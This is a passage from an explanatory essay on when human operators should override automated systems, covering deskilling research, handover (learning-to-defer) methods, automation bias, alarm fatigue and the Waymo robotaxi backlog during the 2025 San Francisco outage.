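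The operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. Normally, a rising level there means the system holds too much water, and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. This time, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank while the system as a whole was losing it. The operators took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor event if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

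The operators had learned a cue that was valid on ordinary days but meant the opposite in this exceptional case. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff there had also cut back the emergency cooling before they found the leak. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a warning that could have corrected the operators in Pennsylvania, but it never reached them.

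### Why rescue stories are a biased sample

Nobody can tell from these cases whether operators who overrule automation are usually right. Lackman and Söderlund chose their two events because the operators had helped. Petrov is famous, and cited in favour of human judgement, because he was right to dismiss the warning of an attack.

Mistaken overrides are rarely reported because safety margins usually prevent them from causing accidents. Suppose operators at many plants overrule an emergency system 100 times in ten years. The system is wrong in 10 of these cases, and the operators prevent an accident each time. It is right in the other 90, but overruling it causes only two accidents. Collected reports would show ten rescues and two accidents, which looks like a strong case for trusting operators, although they were wrong nine times out of ten. The overrides might still be worthwhile if the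 ten accidents they prevented were as bad as the two they caused, so counting how often operators were right is not enough to decide whether to trust them either.

Accident files have the opposite bias because they leave out successful interventions. Few people would have heard of the Lion Air crew who overcame the MCAS fault if the next flight had not crashed. In the process industry, experienced staff told Lackman and Söderlund many stories of people stepping in early enough to prevent an incident, but the researchers found hardly any such cases in the records. Lackman and Söderlund recommend watching operators at their ordinary work instead of relying on accident files or collections of rescues. To correct both biases, the observers would also have to record unnecessary overrides, since collections of rescues leave out harmless mistakes.

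## What happens to that knowledge when software handles the ordinary cases?

An operator can recognise a failing pump because she has heard a healthy one several thousand times. If software runs the water plant and she supervises it from a control room, she no longer gets that experience. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators then lose the practice they need to do the job that remains.

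### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest. At the water plant, software would handle the daily adjustment of valves and chemical doses, leaving the operator to deal with solvent spills, fouled sensors and failures of the software itself. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator usually takes over a process because something is wrong with it, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

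The operator is likely to lose skill, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. An operator who has only watched the software for years may control the process like a beginner. If the process starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged an adjustment, and correcting the swings adds to her work during an emergency.

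She also needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response to a situation nobody planned for. According to Bainbridge, people build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, since people soon forget most of it.

The operator also needs a current picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand build this picture over time by remembering their recent predictions and decisions. Some operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to prepare this way.

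Supervising the software does little to keep this picture up to date. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Managers often have operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Software can also hide a fault by correcting for it. At the water plant, it might open a valve slightly further each day to make up for a clogging filter, and the flow would look normal until the valve was fully open.

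These problems may take years to appear. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills that later generations cannot be expected to have. Suppose the water plant has ten operators when it automates, and each year one retires and is replaced by someone who has never run the plant by hand. After five years, only half of the operators will have run it by hand, and after ten years none will. A company that reviews the change after two years will probably find no harm.

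Bainbridge reasoned from a small number of studies and did not measure how quickly skills fade. Her argument combines four losses: manual skills, diagnostic thinking, awareness of the current process state, and the training of newcomers. Later researchers have mostly studied these separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in the cockpit

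Airline pilots are a good group to study because a simulator can record exactly how they fly. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* that pilots' control movements were related to how much they had flown very recently.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand, without the usual computer guidance. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so automation is only part of the reason they lack practice. The two groups also fly different types of aircraft.

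Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, separated hand skills from thinking skills. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they reported little practice. They had more trouble with the mental work. Casner told Inside Science, a news service, that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*), decide on the next navigational step and recognise failed instruments.

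The two studies seem to disagree about hand skills because they measured different things. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured distance from an ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within safe limits.

Thinking skills matter more than manual skills in exceptional cases. Manual skill will not help a pilot who cannot recognise a failed instrument, or a water-plant operator who trusts a fouled sensor. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. However, they tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so the weak results could partly reflect skills the pilots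 never had.

Some hand skills are also specific to situations that pilots rarely practise. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected, the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. The French accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, listed the absence of any training in flying by hand at that altitude among the contributing causes. The crew's difficulty was partly due to a gap in training rather than a lost skill.

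### Losing track of the present

A highly skilled person can still take over badly if she doesn't know what the process is doing. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 relied on automation to control the aircraft's speed on the approach to San Francisco. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pilots had unknowingly set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed. Any pilot can read an airspeed display, but this crew had left the monitoring to the software.

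*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and software together did better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and knew less about what was going on. Most experiments of this kind are too short for anyone to lose a skill, so these people probably did worse because they had stopped following the process.

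The harm was most likely when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. At the water plant, a screen that estimates water quality from several readings would be safer than software that recommends stopping the line, because with a recommendation the operator no longer has to work out what the readings mean for her decision.

This pattern may not hold in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Professionals who know a plant well may keep track of what it is doing in ways that volunteers in a laboratory task do not.

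### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Medicine provides the most widely discussed field evidence. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the large bowel. Newer equipment uses AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

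*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. It compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

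Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes between the two periods. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, but the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with fuller lists may have worked faster. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably.

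*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of advanced adenomas found did not fall, although a real loss of skill would probably have reduced it. But doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations, too few for the study to detect any but a very large change.

A better reason for doubt is that examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% that the same doctors achieved before they had AI. Deskilling could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered the second period's rates both with and without AI.

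*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which reached different results.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
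| Unaided work after AI | On days without AI, while using it on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% (experienced), 31.9% (less experienced) |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% (experienced), 36.3% (less experienced) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a small improvement to a fall of roughly five percentage points. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted well over a year for many of them, and their progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer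 examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if deskilling is temporary. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors did a run of examinations without it and had time to readjust. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to emergencies, because an operator who takes over from failing software has been using it until that moment.

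Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the drop in the Polish study either. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 before it. If AI caused the decline, it probably changed how they searched for growths. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. Doctors who expect a box to appear around a growth may search less thoroughly and carry the habit over to examinations without AI.

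A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that this kind of evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Not every loss is harmful either. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over one part of an examination, doctors may move their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

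### People who are still learning

Newcomers may never learn a skill if software already does the work. Ong and colleagues, who include doctors and Lufthansa safety staff, call this "never skilling". Research on never skilling mostly uses students, novices and online volunteers, who are easier to recruit than trainee operators.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants could ask an AI chatbot for help with twelve fraction problems, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used the chatbot got 57% of these right, and the others got 74%.

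That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. A third trial, on reading comprehension, gave 76% against 89%.

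In the second trial, participants who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65% on the final problems. Those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison between answers and hints was not randomised, but the groups had performed about equally well beforehand.

People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and paid them the same whether or not they answered correctly. In two of the trials, chatbot users skipped significantly more problems. Lower effort therefore explains part of the effect, and a failure to learn may explain another part. Both differ from losing an established skill over several years.

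Results for programmers are similar. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those who could use AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not work significantly faster. Debugging is the part of programming most like an operator's work in an exceptional case, because it means finding out why a system is doing something nobody intended.

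Gaps in people's knowledge may not show in their AI-assisted work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did worse without AI than their results with it suggested. A plant manager who sees only the joint results of operators and software would likewise have difficulty judging how well the operators would do alone.

### From ordinary skill to rare cases

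These studies all measure ordinary skill, such as flying a standard approach, finding common growths or solving textbook problems, but none measures how well people handle a case the software was not built for.

If people lost their skill at ordinary cases, they would probably find it harder to notice the anomalies in rare ones. Other abilities, such as the general understanding that the Qantas crew relied on, depend less on routine work.

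Automation can also help people in an emergency by giving them time to think. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported less planning when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

Even a moderate loss of skill could greatly weaken the case for letting an operator override the rule. In the invented figures for the plant, an operator who recognised 80 of the 100 exceptional cases could mistake up to 560 ordinary cases for exceptional ones before her overrides did more harm than good. Suppose lack of practice lowers her accuracy from 75% to 60% in exceptional cases and from 92% to 88% in ordinary ones, and she now recognises only 60 of the exceptional cases. The rule would make 36 errors in those 60 cases and she would make 24, so she prevents 12. Each ordinary case that she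 wrongly takes over now adds 0.09 errors on average instead of 0.05. Although she is still much better than the rule in exceptional cases, about 133 such mistakes would now cancel the benefit, less than a quarter of the earlier number.

### Does practice without the software help?

The studies of pilots suggest that recent practice keeps hand-flying skills sharp, though they compare pilots who already differed in how much they flew. In a controlled trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, AI help during mathematics practice lowered school students' results when they later worked without it. A version of the AI that guided students instead of giving them answers reduced the harm.

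*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to think about when to hand work over to an AI assistant. When these people later worked without the assistant, their scores were close to, but no better than, those of people who had never had it. The feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill without improving on ordinary practice.

Regulators and airlines already act on the idea that practice helps. The US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. Ong and colleagues report that European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. They also propose that doctors regularly work without AI and that hospitals use these cases to check the doctors' skills. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't show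 how much practice is enough.

The Polish results suggest that not all unaided work preserves skill. Those doctors had many days without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If they had become used to waiting for the software's cues, they may have needed feedback on what they missed as well as more examinations. None of the studies described here randomly assigned working operators to regular unaided practice and then tested them on an unfamiliar failure, which would be the most relevant experiment.

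Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Some operators would welcome the manual control. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

Manual control in each shift would keep the operator familiar with the normal process but give her little experience of rare faults. A simulator can expose her to more of those than she would meet in a career. The training also has to go beyond memorised responses, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge suggested using faults that the trainer knows and the trainee does not, so that the trainee practises diagnosing them from the available information. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in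 training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

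## How can anyone tell in time that a case is exceptional?

Practice can keep an operator able to handle unusual cases, but she still has to notice them. At the hypothetical water plant, only one decision in 200 is exceptional, and the rule is nearly always right about the other 199. Authority to override the rule improves decisions only if she uses it on the right cases. Sometimes she picks the cases herself, and sometimes the software escalates them to her.

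### How many mistaken takeovers can the plant afford?

If an operator recognises 80 of the 100 exceptional cases, at most 560 mistaken takeovers of ordinary ones are acceptable. This limit depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of decisions that are exceptional | 0.005 |
| *s* | Share of exceptional cases she takes over | 0.80 |
| *G* | Fall in the error rate when she decides an exceptional case | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
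| *L* | Rise in the error rate when she decides an ordinary case | 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05 |
| *w* | Cost of an error in an exceptional case, relative to one in an ordinary case | 1 |

Out of *N* decisions, she takes over *N* × *p* × *s* exceptional cases, which saves *N* × *p* × *s* × *G* × *w*. If she also takes over a share *f* of the ordinary cases, she adds a cost of *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*. The saving and the cost are equal when:

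*f* = *s* × (*G* × *w* / *L*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

At the plant, the limit is 0.80 × 7 × 0.005 / 0.995, or about 2.8% of ordinary cases. If an error in an exceptional case does ten times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, the limit rises to about 28%. Above about 36 times, the limit passes 100%, so she could take over every ordinary case as well and still reduce the total harm from errors.

The limit on mistaken takeovers falls quickly as exceptional cases become rarer. If only one decision in 100,000 were exceptional and all errors were equally harmful, a person's takeovers would do as much good as harm if she mistakenly took over about one in 18,000 ordinary cases.

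The formula also shows how sure she needs to be that a single case is exceptional. If the probability is *q*, taking over helps when *q* × 0.35 is larger than (1 − *q*) × 0.05, or when *q* is above 12.5%. She can therefore be wrong about most of the cases she takes over and still improve the total. When mistakes in exceptional cases count ten times as much, the threshold falls to 1.4%.

All of this assumes that she is better than the rule in exceptional cases. At Three Mile Island the operators did worse than the automatic cooling system in the case that mattered, so *G* was negative, and picking such cases more accurately would have done more harm. The formula also uses averages, but the ordinary cases she mistakes for exceptional ones probably look odd, and the rule may do worse on those than its usual 97%.

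### Letting the software hand over the case

A learned model can estimate its own chance of being wrong, and the simplest handover rule uses that estimate. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition, analysed the rule in 1970. The software hands a case over when its estimated chance of error is greater than the cost of handing over divided by the cost of an error. If sending the operator to look at a line costs a twentieth as much as a wrong decision, the software should decide by itself only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 95%.

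Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handover, so it ignores who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. The model would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the software on the person's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so that it learns where she tends to go wrong. They proved that ordinary rejection, the approach that descends from Chow, is equivalent to learning to defer when the person does equally well on every case.

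*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is for the software to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer. The table applies this rule to three situations at the water plant, with invented figures, and compares it with a version of Chow's rule that hands over a case when the software's confidence is below 80%.

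| Situation | Software is right | Operator is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reading after a storm | 60% | 85% | Operator decides | Operator decides |
| Milky water after a pipe repair | 70% | 55% | Operator decides | Software decides |
| High reading after a filter wash | 90% | 97% | Software decides | Operator decides |

The comparison can also include the operator's time. If each handover counted as a tenth of an error, the software would keep the filter-wash cases, because her lead on them is only seven points.

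Mozannar and Sontag show that training the software by itself and comparing it with a separate estimate of the operator's accuracy can fail when the model is simple. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on everything has to fit both groups and does badly on both. A model trained together with the expert can ignore the larger group and learn the smaller one well. They train it this way by adding "hand over" to the model's possible answers and counting that answer as correct whenever the expert was right.

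This has a drawback when no operator is available, because a model that has learned to leave storm readings to her may handle them poorly.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists extensions of the method that choose among several experts, predict quantities instead of categories, or handle several tasks at once. But much of the early evidence comes from simulated people. Madras and colleagues partly simulated their decision-makers because real decision data are hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-ray test.

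Exceptional cases are difficult for all these methods. To learn that the operator is right in 85% of storm readings, the software needs records of many storms, each with her decision and a laboratory result. It has no such records for solvent spills. Her accuracy may also have changed since the records were made, for instance through deskilling.

### Why confidence misleads on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose engineers fit a simple model to past readings that all lie between 0 and 10 units, and it learns this formula:

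log odds that the water is dirty = 2 × (reading − 4)

A reading of 5 gives a probability of 88%. A reading of 40, which the plant has never had before, gives a probability of almost exactly 100%. Such a reading may well mean trapped air or a broken sensor, so the model is most confident where it has the least evidence. Its probability depends on how far the reading lies from the boundary between clean and dirty, not on whether the engineers had similar readings. The model also has to divide 100% between only two answers, clean and dirty, so it cannot assign any probability to a broken sensor.

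More complex models can fail in the same way. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, yet image-recognition software labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. They searched for images that would fool the software, so their result doesn't measure how often this happens in use. Language models are often confidently wrong on hard scans, and they can make the same mistake in more ordinary work. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models that explained radiology reports to patients made most of their safety-critical errors with high stated confidence. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

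Engineers can add a separate detector that compares each new input with the training data and passes anything too different to a person. At the plant, the detector could escalate any reading above 10. "Too different" is harder to define for images. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical a new image was. The models scored photographs of house numbers as more typical than the kind of pictures they were trained on.

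Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the solvent spill. At a normal turbidity reading of about 1, the model's estimated probability of clean water is 99.8%, and the input looks like thousands of earlier ones.

### What an independent check adds

To detect the solvent, the plant needs information from another source, such as a laboratory sample or a phone call from the lorry driver. Some waterworks, including Warsaw's, attach sensors to live mussels, which close their shells when the water is polluted. Nobody has to specify the pollutant in advance.

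A second check helps less if it tends to fail when the first one does. Suppose silt fouls each of two turbidity sensors on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each sensor's fouling comes from storms that foul both, they fail together on at least one day in 200, which is at least 50 times as often. A second model trained on the same records as the first has a similar weakness, since it has probably learned the same mistakes.

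Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of 20,000 decisions are exceptional, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 1,075 decisions, of which 80 are exceptional. If the operator takes over every flagged case, she prevents 28 errors but causes about 50 new ones.

She does much better if she treats a flag as a reason to look. Suppose she walks to the line each time and is right nine times out of ten about whether the case is exceptional. She then takes control in 72 exceptional cases and about 100 ordinary ones, which prevents 25 errors and adds 5. This works only if she looks at something the detector did not use, such as the water itself. If she checks the same reading on a screen, she will probably repeat the detector's mistakes.

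### When the operator sides with the machine

Automation bias can make an operator miss an exceptional case or ignore its signs. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column that appeared in The Straits Times.

People also leave errors uncorrected when they have all the information needed to spot them. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one student exercise each. Every exercise came with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. The fair score was 8 in one version, which had four right answers, and 2 in the other, which had only one. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the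 5 came from a colleague or that it came from an AI system, and then asked for their own score.

When the 5 was too harsh and came from a colleague, the teachers' scores were on average 1.39 points away from the fair score. The AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points (22%) after adjustment for differences such as the teachers' subject and region, but by only 0.20 points (14%) without adjustment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

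The list showed teachers the errors, so the study measured their willingness to correct a score rather than their ability to notice that it was wrong. Real cases rarely come with such a list, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty and time pressure could push people either way. Much of the error also remained when the score came from a colleague, which suggests that teachers stay close to any number they are given.

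The reason for the AI effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers thought a harsh AI grader was more competent, but also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance. A plant's most enthusiastic users of new software may therefore not be its best supervisors.

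Explanations can make wrong advice harder to reject. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues gave 10 readers 100 chest cases with a language model's diagnosis and reasons. In the strong setup, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's description of the images and was right 76% of the time, while in the weak setup, GPT-4o saw the images and was right 27% of the time.

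Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct advice but also multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by 1.71. If 30% of readers would otherwise accept a wrong diagnosis, a better explanation would raise that to about 42%. In one case, the model mistook a growth in a woman's chest wall for a different tumour and gave a persuasive reason, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting wrong advice. The teachers' knowledge did not help in this way, probably because correcting their scores took no special knowledge.

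Operators also need to give more weight to their own view when they have information the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong tested whether people do this when they predict product demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights every time.

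Suppose a program forecasts sales of 100 units and a planner guesses 60. If she guessed lower because she knows about a cancelled order that the program doesn't account for, the forecast should be close to 60. If she has no special information, it should be close to 100. A planner who always averages the two numbers would forecast 80 both times, which is about 20 units off in each case. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

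Simple measures can reduce the habit. Telling people which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. Getting them to depart from the algorithm only because of facts it lacked cut error by 34%. The water plant could do something similar by listing the rule's inputs beside each decision. If the list showed only turbidity and time, an operator who smelled solvent would know that the rule had not taken the smell into account.

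Confidence displays carry a different risk. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight overall but also made less effort when the AI was confident. That saves time on familiar cases, but when an unfamiliar input makes the software falsely confident, people check less when they most need to.

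### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

If a detector raises 1,075 flags and only 80 are real, its operator will find nothing wrong about 12 times out of 13. After a few months she may silence the alarm without looking, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no action from clinical staff.

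Ignoring such alarms is sometimes reasonable. At the plant, only 7.4% of flagged cases are exceptional, and taking over helps only above 12.5%, so an operator with no time to look would be right to let the rule run. If errors in exceptional cases were ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 1.4%, and dismissing the same alarms would be a serious mistake.

A stricter detector can catch more exceptional cases in practice because people still respond to its flags. Suppose the plant resets the detector so that it flags only 50% of exceptional cases and 0.5% of ordinary ones. It then raises about 150 flags, 50 of them for exceptional cases. If the operator checks every flag, she sees all 50. She would have seen about 27 if she had checked a random third of the 1,075 flags from the original setting.

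Experiments with advice suggest the same thing, although they did not study alarms. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predicting risk received an algorithm's advice either every time or only when it was likely to help. Those who received it selectively made more accurate predictions and responded more strongly to the advice. The researchers conjecture that people get used to frequent advice. People who saw the advice every time also began to imitate the algorithm's past predictions, which could remove the independent judgment that makes a second opinion useful.

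McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, reached a similar result with a simulated hiring task in which each person made 25 decisions. They designed several recommendation programs, some of which could withhold a recommendation and leave the decision to the person. They based the best one on the assumption that people follow a recommendation only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both unassisted people and any algorithm alone. This is unusual. In a review of 53 studies that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16.

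When the hiring program in these experiments gives no recommendation, the manager knows she has to decide. But when a detector at the plant raises no flag, the rule stays in control, and the operator may assume that someone has checked.

### Who gets the blame

An operator who recognises an exceptional case may still follow the rule because overruling it would make her responsible for the outcome. There is good evidence that recommendations change decisions in a way that fits this explanation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who already received a defendant's predicted risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk.

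The risk calculation stayed the same, so a change in decisions could come from the recommendation. Albright compared defendants who scored 13, just below the line between moderate and high risk, with those who scored 14, just above it, before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the predicted risk, which some had not done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in cases near the line.

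Albright attributes the change to judges' concern about blame. If a judge follows a state recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with those who wrote the recommendation. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article about the research, adds that judges may otherwise lean towards harsh decisions, since only their lenient mistakes come to light. The results are consistent with Albright's explanation, but the study did not measure how much blame judges expected.

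In this case the protection from blame probably helped, since judges had been releasing only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The same protection would work against an operator who has a good reason to depart from a recommendation. If she restarts a line that the rule has stopped, she will have to explain any harm, but she may never have to explain leaving a line of clear water stopped. Fear of blame does not prevent all overrides, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overruled the program. But that fear may discourage cautious operators more than overconfident ones.

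### When many cases arrive at once

Even if the software escalates exactly the right cases, people may not have time to deal with them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

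Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own account of the outage. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

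The software's designers had provided for a dark traffic light, but this case was exceptional because so many lights were dark at the same time. Handover rules applied to each case separately don't account for the number of cases, because they assume that every handover causes the same delay, when the delay grows with the length of the queue.

Suppose 20 staff each take half a minute to answer a request from a robotaxi, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute and get an answer almost at once. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person. A car that waits that long at a junction blocks other cars. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking one another,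 so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the remote-help system treats each car separately.

Researchers have worked on limiting how many cases software hands over. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how much work each expert receives. A limit on the average workload would not have been enough in San Francisco, because the yearly average was probably low and the requests came within hours. The software would have needed to change its threshold as the queue grew, or to park cars somewhere safe before they reached a junction.

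Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. It said it had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was small, and was now giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is an improvement depends on how often staff had been correcting the cars, which the company did not report. If staff nearly always confirmed the software's choice, the requests mostly added delay. If they often corrected it, the cars will now make some of those mistakes uncorrected, during regional outages, when traffic is already most disrupted.

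## Who has the last word in aircraft, reactors, ships and power grids?

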